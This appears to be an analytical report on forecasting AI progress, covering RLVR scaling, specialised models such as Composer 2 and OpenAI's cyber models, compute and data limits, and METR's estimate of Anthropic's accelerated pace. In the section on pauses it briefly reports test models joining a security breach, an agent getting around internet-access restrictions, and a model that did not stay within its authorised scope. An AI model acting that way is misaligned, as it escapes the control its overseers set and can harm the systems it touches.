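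Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RLVR, they arrived at this formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log10(RLVR compute / reference compute)

The first term, f, is the score after a fixed reference amount of RLVR, and it was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The second term contains g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RLVR compute. This gain was larger for models that had seen more tokens in pretraining, and slightly larger for bigger models. Better pretraining therefore raised both the score at a given amount of RLVR and the gain from adding more.

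There is less evidence about the ceiling itself. Only the models with 20 million parameters had trained for long enough to estimate one, and among them a lower pretraining loss went with a higher ceiling. As a check outside chess, Shen and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points in its pretraining, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and trained each version further on mathematics. The later versions again scored higher and improved faster. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise reports that models with a higher pass@k before RLVR perform better after it.

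In the chess experiments, the best split of compute between pretraining and RLVR depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RLVR's best share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. Much of the RLVR was wasted on a weak base model, but once the base was good enough, more RLVR helped more than additional pretraining. Pretraining was still better for raising pass@16, which RLVR barely changed in the larger models.

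Shen and colleagues warn that the relationship holds only locally. On easy puzzles, strong models already scored close to the maximum, so g looked smaller for them. The same could happen on public benchmarks, where a better base model might seem to learn more slowly only because the test has become too easy for it.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI built GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though better base models may make RLVR more productive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a temporary opportunity to save compute. Until late 2024, most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining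 and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and good post-training data take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at programming, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

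Post-training can't keep improving models for so little compute, because it uses more as it is scaled up. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. The table shows how total compute would grow at that rate if pretraining stayed at 100 units.

| Month | Post-training compute | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 200 |
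| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The first hundredfold increase in RLVR compute only doubles total training compute, but the next tenfold increase makes the total more than five times as large. Some laboratories started with less room to increase RLVR compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, had already used 3.75% as much compute for RLVR as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the fast growth in RLVR compute to end within little more than a year.

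The GPT-4o lineage gained 21.2 points in a period when laboratories could multiply RLVR compute very cheaply, so its gains are hard to extrapolate. Another 15 months of further training on one base model might add less for the same percentage increase in spending, unless methods improve enough to compensate. In a later analysis, Epoch AI says too little data on post-training compute is public to estimate how fast post-training methods are improving.

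### Do the two kinds of progress multiply each other?

Lambert thinks post-training mainly draws out valuable behaviour already latent in the base model, and that a bigger base model can absorb a wider range of changes. His own team raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

The main objection Lambert considers in Interconnects is that post-training teaches specific skills, since some developers improved their results in mathematics by adding millions of worked examples. He replies that most of that gain came from the first part of the data, and that RLVR on a few thousand problems later did far better. So few problems should not have been enough if the model had needed to learn mathematics from scratch. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to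 tell whether a skill is really new, but he expected drawing out existing ability to remain the more efficient approach in the near future.

He also saw GPT-4.5 as a more exciting base for OpenAI to build on, but OpenAI never made it the main model.

A laboratory with a fixed budget can substitute RLVR for pretraining, or the reverse. GPT-5 is the best example, and Epoch AI's tenfold saving is a rough measure of how far the substitution went. But the experiments with chess, mathematics and Llama 4 Scout suggest that over successive models, each makes the other more valuable. Suppose that an old base model scores 40% after some RLVR and gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in RLVR, while a new one scores 50% and gains 6. After a hundred times more RLVR, the old model scores 48% and the new one 62%, so the new model's lead grows from 10 points to 14.

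The rate of gains from further training depends on the rate of gains from new base models, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add the two. If new base models stop improving, gains from further training should eventually slow too. Outsiders don't know how strong this effect is in the largest commercial models. To measure it, they would need results for two of those base models after the same RLVR training.

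## Do models specialised for one field improve faster than general ones?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and began offering a cybersecurity version to selected customers two weeks later, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody can pretrain a large base model in two weeks, so specialised models can seem to improve much faster than general ones in a single field. But a forecaster can't tell from a quick gain after a release whether specialised models also improve faster over a whole year.

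### How to specialise a model

The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples, which works like instruction tuning but uses good answers from a single field. If the field has enough text, the developer can first continue pretraining on it. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, did both for its coding model Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5 (disclosed), which has about a trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters.

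Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in environments that imitate its customers' work. For each task, the model received a codebase, a request and the same tools as in the finished product, and made several attempts. The reward depended on whether the code was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice. This is similar to the reinforcement learning in broad post-training, except that all the tasks come from one field.

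A developer can also build tooling around a model without changing its parameters. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had a model write many candidate programs for each problem. Their system grouped the programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn. With this tooling, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

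### Why the first gains come quickly

All three methods avoid the cost of pretraining from scratch. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) compares three companies' models and finds that each company started from a strong existing one. Much of the work in programming and cybersecurity is also easy to check automatically.

A company with customers also has data that its competitors lack. Cursor runs reinforcement learning on its production traffic, according to Schmid. It built its private test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two public tests, though its written request is much shorter. A general laboratory may have few tasks like these to train on.

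Gains from specialised training can stop early because the base model limits what that training can achieve. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted Cursor's own code better received higher rewards afterwards. Specialised training can also run out of useful tasks, or improve one skill while making a related one worse.

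Composer 2 doesn't seem to have reached such a limit. During reinforcement learning, its average success rate rose, and so did the share of tasks it solved at least once in several attempts. In many of the experiments on smaller models, that share had fallen. Cursor therefore seems to have taught the model to solve more problems and made it more reliable on those it could already solve sometimes.

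### A specialised o1 against a general o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the clearest comparison. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI built a specialised system called o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and adding a human-designed strategy for choosing which solutions to submit.

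Under the same rules as the human contestants, the system had ten hours for six problems and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on 256 random test inputs. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, then ranked the groups using a learned score and the results of several tests. It submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest parts.

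OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general reasoning model, without this strategy. The model made about 1,000 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that used the most computation. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions picked at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
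| o1-ioi, without a selection strategy | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, with the simple selection rule | 50 | 395.64 |

The strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score under the contest rules. The score rose by another 149 points when OpenAI relaxed the limit on submissions, so the system could have won gold within the limit if it had recognised its best programs. o3 was better at checking its own work. Through reinforcement learning, it had learned to write a slow but simple solution to some problems and compare its results with those of a faster solution before submitting the faster one. This was a version of the selection strategy that OpenAI's engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

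On the programming site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1807, and adding the full strategy raised it to 2214, the rating of the specialised system, o1-ioi. The strategy accounted for about three quarters of o1-ioi's 541-point gain over o1. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the strategy, 510 points above o1-ioi.

The result shows that further general training can quickly overtake a specialised system, but not that general training is more efficient. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, and the version it tested on the olympiad problems also had newer training data. A specialised o3 might have done better still. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, but it reports that the problems came out after the model's training cutoff and that a search found none of them in the training data. It published the result in February 2025,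 so o1-ioi's advantage over the company's general models lasted only months.

o3's improvement also extended beyond contests. It scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of ordinary software repairs in which OpenAI later found faulty problems. A strategy for choosing olympiad submissions would have been little help there.

Tooling remained useful for weaker models. It helped Samadi and colleagues reach gold-medal level in this one contest with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, after developers of several proprietary models had already claimed the same result.

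### Coding models that start from open weights

Cursor published Composer 2's results in March 2026, alongside those of its base model and two leading general models. The scores are percentages and come from Cursor's own tests, except for Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
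| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On CursorBench, specialisation added 25.3 points and took Composer 2 past Opus 4.6. The gains on the two public tests were smaller, and they depend on whose figures for Kimi K2.5 you use. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, reports that it scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which reduces Composer 2's gain there from 8.6 points to 0.7. Moonshot's Terminal-Bench figure reduces the gain from 14.4 points to 10.9.

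Some of the improvement probably comes from practice with Cursor's tools, which Composer 2 used throughout its training. This helps Cursor's customers, but the model may not have improved as much at programming outside Cursor.

GPT-5.4, the best general model, scored higher than Composer 2 on all three tests. Composer 2's advantage was cost. Cursor reports that a CursorBench task costs about as much with Composer 2 as with smaller models or with larger ones on low-effort settings. But Cursor compares its own cost of serving the model with the prices other companies charge, which may include a profit.

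Composer improved quickly between versions. Composer 2 scored 17.1 points higher than Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, while Opus 4.6 scored 9.8 points higher than Opus 4.5. But Composer 1.5 was behind Opus 4.5, so Composer 2 could catch up using existing methods and base models. That pace is harder to sustain once a model reaches the frontier.

Cognition, another maker of programming agents, shows a similar pattern. Aigazine reports that a preview of its SWE-1.6 model scored 51.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 40.1% for SWE-1.5. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher, at 53.6% and 56.8%. Both had come out in February, while Cognition's *Research* page dates the release of SWE-1.6 to 7 April.

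Its successor, SWE-1.7, is built on Kimi K2.7, according to a statement by Cognition that TraeAI reposted (disclosed). Cognition's own test suggests that an open base can be far behind the leading general model. In June 2026, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gave Claude Opus 4.8, the leading general model, 34.3% on the main set of tasks, and gave Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, 16%. A company that started from Kimi K2.6 would have had to more than double the model's score on that test to match Claude Opus 4.8.

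### OpenAI's cybersecurity models

OpenAI can specialise its own strongest models, so it doesn't start at this disadvantage. Three of its cybersecurity models from 2026 each started from a newer general model than the one before:

| Specialised model | First release | Starting model | Delay after the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | GPT-5.5 (inferred from the name) | 2 weeks |
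| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (disclosed) | 5 weeks |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | GPT-6 Astra (reported) | 9 weeks |

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the specialised model also did better than Anthropic's Mythos 5.

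GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over OpenAI's general models was brief on at least one kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, came out 17 days after the update. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on an internal test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them.

The next specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and at finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. It did worse on the report-writing test, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI let the models take twice as many turns.

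GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. This was the largest difference between the models, and most of it reflects refusals rather than skill. It matters to a security team, but a forecaster who counts it as a gain in capability will greatly overstate how much the extra training taught the model.

Refusals complicate the figures for GPT-6 Cyber too. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks on one test, all of which GPT-6 Astra refused. A fairer comparison is a test that involved finding weaknesses in websites, where GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of them and Astra found 32%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the security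 tasks Astra attempted.

Comparisons across generations show larger gains. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also produced working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced them for 166 with the same testing system. But OpenAI had also moved to a stronger general model, so these figures combine the gains from that model and from specialisation.

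The general model may well contribute more than the specialised training. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges in an evaluation the security company carried out with OpenAI, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, which made the large jump in attack skills earlier in the year, was also a general model.

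Irregular's evaluation provides some outside evidence for the general models, but nearly all the figures for the specialised ones come from OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results is limited. The Firefox flaws are better supported, because Mozilla rated them and fixed many of them. They show that the model is useful, but they don't show how many flaws Astra would have found with the same effort and fewer refusals. OpenAI released a newer general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 days after GPT-6 Cyber, so the specialised model may already have lost part of its lead.

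### Specialists that teach a general model

Developers can also train specialised models first and then combine their skills in one general model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). For each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, DeepSeek fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on examples and then used reinforcement learning with rewards for that field. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort.

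More than ten specialists then taught a single student model through a process called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the training program compares its probabilities for each next token with the specialists'. It then adjusts the student to reduce this total:

loss = sum over specialists of w_i × D_KL(student, specialist i)

The weight w_i sets how much specialist i counts. D_KL measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the specialist's and is zero when they are identical. If the student gives two possible tokens 50% each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, D_KL is about 0.51. Because the student trains on its own answers, the specialists' probabilities can correct mistakes it actually makes.

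This replaced a stage in which DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on many fields at once. DeepSeek says the new method largely avoids the loss of skill that often occurs when a developer mixes fields in this way or averages the specialists' parameters. Comparing each specialist with the finished model in the specialist's field would help test that claim. The general improvement from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro isn't enough to confirm it, because V4-Pro also has a new base model with more than twice as many parameters.

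Even with this method, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading laboratories' models by about three to six months in reasoning. But if distillation works as well as DeepSeek says, specialist teams can work in parallel and pass most of their gains to the general model at its next release. Progress in narrow fields would then speed up general progress, and it would be hard for specialised models to pull far ahead of general ones.

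### Why a head start isn't a faster rate

Suppose that a general model scores 40 on some test, and that new general versions gain an average of 2 points a month. A developer takes one month to specialise each version and adds 8 points. In that month, the specialised model gains four times as much as the general line does. If new general versions arrive every four months, the two lines score as follows:

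| General version released in month | General score | Score of the specialised version, one month later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 48 |
| 4 | 48 | 56 |
| 8 | 56 | 64 |
| 12 | 64 | 72 |

Both lines gain 24 points in 12 months, so specialisation raises the score but not the rate of improvement. Each specialised model leads for three months before the next general one catches up. More generally, the lead lasts for S/g − d months, where S is the gain from specialisation on a given test, g is the general models' monthly gain on the same test, and d is the number of months the developer needs to specialise a model.

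Specialised models can keep improving faster than general ones only if S grows from one generation to the next. OpenAI's cybersecurity models don't show whether it does. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 3.8 points higher than its starting model on one test, GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 8.3 points higher than its starting model on a different test. OpenAI didn't use the same test for all three pairs, and a point can be harder to gain on one test than on another.

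The evidence for a faster start is much stronger. OpenAI produced specialised versions in two to nine weeks, and these did better than their starting models on several tests. There is also some evidence for lower cost, mainly from Cursor's own figures. Within one field, further training may therefore add more per month than new base models do (Claim 3) for the first weeks after a release, but none of these models shows that this lasts for a year.

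General models can lose a lead too. PYMNTS reports that the top model on a widely used index of general ability changed again in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon. A general model that loses the lead may still be useful in many fields, but a specialised model that loses it in its own field has to compete on price, access or fit with a particular product.

A specialised model's lead should last longest where general models improve slowly, because a smaller g makes S/g larger. Slow improvement is most likely in fields where the necessary data are private or the large laboratories see little reason to train. The lead should be shorter in programming and cybersecurity, since every leading laboratory works on them. For these two fields, adding a head start of a few months to the trend in general models is a safer way to forecast than projecting a specialised model's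 first gain forward.

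## What could lengthen or shorten the time between leaps?

A laboratory can specialise an existing model within weeks, but the date of its next base model depends on things it can't change as quickly: how many chips it has, how much good data it can collect, whether its safety rules allow it to train and release the model, and how quickly its researchers find better methods. A problem with any of these can delay a leap or make it smaller, and the laboratory can often choose between a later leap and a smaller one.

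### The wait for ten times more compute

Suppose that a laboratory always gives pretraining the same share of its chips and that every run takes equally long. The wait between runs then depends on s, the compute of the new run relative to the last one, and g, the factor by which the laboratory's computing capacity grows each year:

months between runs = 12 × ln(s) / ln(g)

| Size of the new run | Capacity grows 3 times a year | Capacity grows 5 times a year | Capacity grows 10 times a year |
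|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the last | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times the last | 25 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 times the last | 50 months | 34 months | 24 months |

If a laboratory's computing capacity grows fivefold a year, it must wait about 17 months before it can do a training run with ten times the compute of its last one. At threefold growth, it must wait about 25 months. Doing such a run every nine to twelve months would require capacity to grow 10- to 22-fold a year, and Josh You of Epoch AI considers even fivefold growth ambitious. If base models do arrive every nine to twelve months, each can use only about 3 to 5 times as much compute as the last at fivefold growth, or 2 to 3 times at threefold growth.

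Better methods make up much of the difference. If pretraining efficiency doubles every five months, as in Epoch AI's high estimate, a laboratory that triples its chips each year could train a model with ten times the effective compute every 10 months, and one with fivefold growth a year could do so every 8 or 9 months. Those intervals fit the leap account well, but they depend on the high estimate. If efficiency doubles only once a year, the wait is 12 to 15 months.

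Compute growth affects both the size and the timing of leaps. A laboratory that gets chips more slowly than it planned can either delay its training run or train a smaller model on schedule.

### Chips, money and electricity

Outsiders' estimates for finished models suggest growth in pretraining compute closer to threefold than fivefold a year. Nesov estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 32 months after GPT-4, used 8 to 15 times its pretraining compute. That implies growth by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8 a year. His estimate for models of 2028 to 2030 implies average growth by a factor of 2.4 to 4.1 a year since GPT-4.

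Spending plans suggest a similar range. Tom's Hardware put the combined investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. If spending keeps growing at that rate, computing capacity can triple each year only if a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much compute as it did the year before. For capacity to grow fivefold each year, a dollar would have to buy 2.8 times as much.

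A laboratory can scale up its training runs faster than its computing capacity grows by giving one run a larger share of its chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Claude Mythos Preview might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. If a laboratory's capacity triples each year, doubling one run's share of the chips lets that run happen almost eight months earlier. But the laboratory can't keep doubling the share, so later leaps would return to the slower schedule.

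Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to serve its models. That would have left about 280,000 GPUs for everything else at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken most of these for months. Josh You did not expect another run of that size before 2027.

A training run is more efficient when all its chips are in one place. In 2025, outsiders thought that only one data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Other companies would have had to link several sites. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of operating AI data centres, xAI's newer Colossus 2 was first, at about 946 megawatts. A site this large needs about as much electricity as a big power station produces, so a late grid connection can delay a run even if the chips have arrived.

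Politics and finance could also slow the construction of data centres. In a news round-up, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and newly elected Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres in November 2026. The same week, Microsoft was losing patience with delays and costs at the smaller cloud companies that rent it computing capacity, and technology shares fell sharply. Customers had used AI more in August and September, but their spending had barely grown because prices were falling. However, the American utility Duke Energy kept its $103 billion investment plan. Slower construction would affect training runs in 2028 and later, which depend on data centres that companies have yet to build, but it would not stop a run on chips that a laboratory already has.

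Server memory limits the size of a base model, so delays in the supply of memory chips could postpone a large leap without postponing smaller ones.

### Does the supply of text limit the next runs?

A larger run also needs more data. In the Chinchilla example, a run with ten times more compute used about 3.2 times more tokens. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 130 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter, which is closer to commercial practice.

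Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, adjusted for quality and for the value of repeating text in training, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. A run ten times larger would need about 180 trillion tokens at the lower ratio, which is within the central estimate, and about 410 trillion at the higher one, which exceeds it.

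A shortage of text would make leaps smaller rather than delay them, because a laboratory can still start a training run on schedule with the text it has. It can repeat good text more often, use fewer tokens per parameter, or add synthetic data, which is text and code written by other models. Synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics and programming, so it may improve a new base model more in those fields than in others. A leap that depends on it could therefore be narrower than earlier ones. Unchecked synthetic data can also pass one model's mistakes on to the next.

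When METR examined Anthropic's internal records in autumn 2026, it saw no sign that a shortage of data, training compute, compute for experiments or better methods would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident in this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI paused work on its models twice in 2026 for safety reasons. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company stopped some model development for two weeks in the summer, after two models it was testing took part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-6 Astra had no part in the breach, but OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing it in September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable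 models because an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

The two-week pause is short compared with the nine to twelve months between base models, adding only about 5% to a ten-month interval. The effect of the September pause is harder to judge from release dates, because OpenAI still launched GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in the weeks after it paused training.

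Pausing training delays a new capability itself, while withholding a finished model delays outsiders' access to it. The laboratory's own researchers may already be using the withheld model. Mythos Preview's leap, for example, can be dated to February 2026, when Anthropic had an early version, to April, when it released the model to selected partners, or to June, when the first comparable model became public.

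The delay also distorts the apparent time between leaps:

observed interval = actual interval + delay for the new model − delay for the old model

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new base model every 10 months and releases three consecutive models after delays of one, four and one months. Outsiders see gaps of 13 and then 7 months between releases. They might conclude that progress slowed and then sped up, although the laboratory worked at the same pace throughout. If every model had been delayed by four months, outsiders would have seen the correct 10-month gaps, but each release would have come four months after the model was finished.

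Anthropic had several withheld models in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that METR examined under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. They probably don't all have new base models, since three large pretraining runs in so short a time would be unusual (inferred). Claude Fable 5.2 may be one of them, as it came out on 9 November, four days after METR published its findings.

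Some of the apparent slowdown after Mythos Preview was a delay in release. Anthropic's best public score on its own index barely moved between June and September, but the company was finishing these stronger models in those months.

A joint slowdown could have a larger effect than one company's pause. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits on pretraining loss, which, if adopted by laboratories, would cap the size of each leap until developers met the conditions for going further.

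### What METR measured when it reported a doubled pace

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's call to slow down (for example, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, compute and benchmark results.

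METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, as measured by the company's own index, the AECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3.

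The ratio depends on which models METR includes and how it fits the trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a lower figure, 1.7, because it left out the newest unreleased models. The September card for Opus 5.5 also did not report a doubling, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives that card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5.

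| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, according to thezvi | At least 1.5 |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the ratio is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. For a forecast of the best AI from any company, 1.4 is the more cautious starting point.

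The Mythos Preview leap accounts for almost half of the doubling. Anthropic's earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 means a gain of about 26 points in a year, 12 more than before. Mythos Preview's jump above the trend contributed 5.8 of those 12 points. The other 6 or so could come from a faster climb or from another leap of similar size. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

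Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. According to KSL, METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public version understated the acceleration.

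The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. METR also thinks that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But METR says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

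### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Todd's explanation for Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to account for the whole year's acceleration, though it could still apply to that model. METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, other causes alone would have raised its pace to about 1.2 times the earlier rate, and AI would have added the rest. METR stresses that the 80% figure is very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

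Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using its strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and finishing some tasks 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company's progress by the same amount.

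Controlled experiments have also become harder to run. METR (2026) described the problem in February, after studying the productivity of 10 software developers from an earlier experiment and 47 new ones. The developers who gain most from AI, and the tasks on which it helps most, may be missing from such a study, which would make the measured speedup too low. Researchers can't simply use developers' own estimates instead, because METR had already found that these can be quite unreliable.

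Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled researchers' effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. As a rough illustration, suppose that coding contributes one third of research output and other work two thirds, with output proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). Eight times as much code then doubles the output. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, the true gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

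We can learn less about pace from OpenAI's public measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which no model OpenAI had previously released met, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rating describes what the model can do, not how much faster OpenAI works with it. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. We therefore don't know whether its research has accelerated as much as Anthropic's. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

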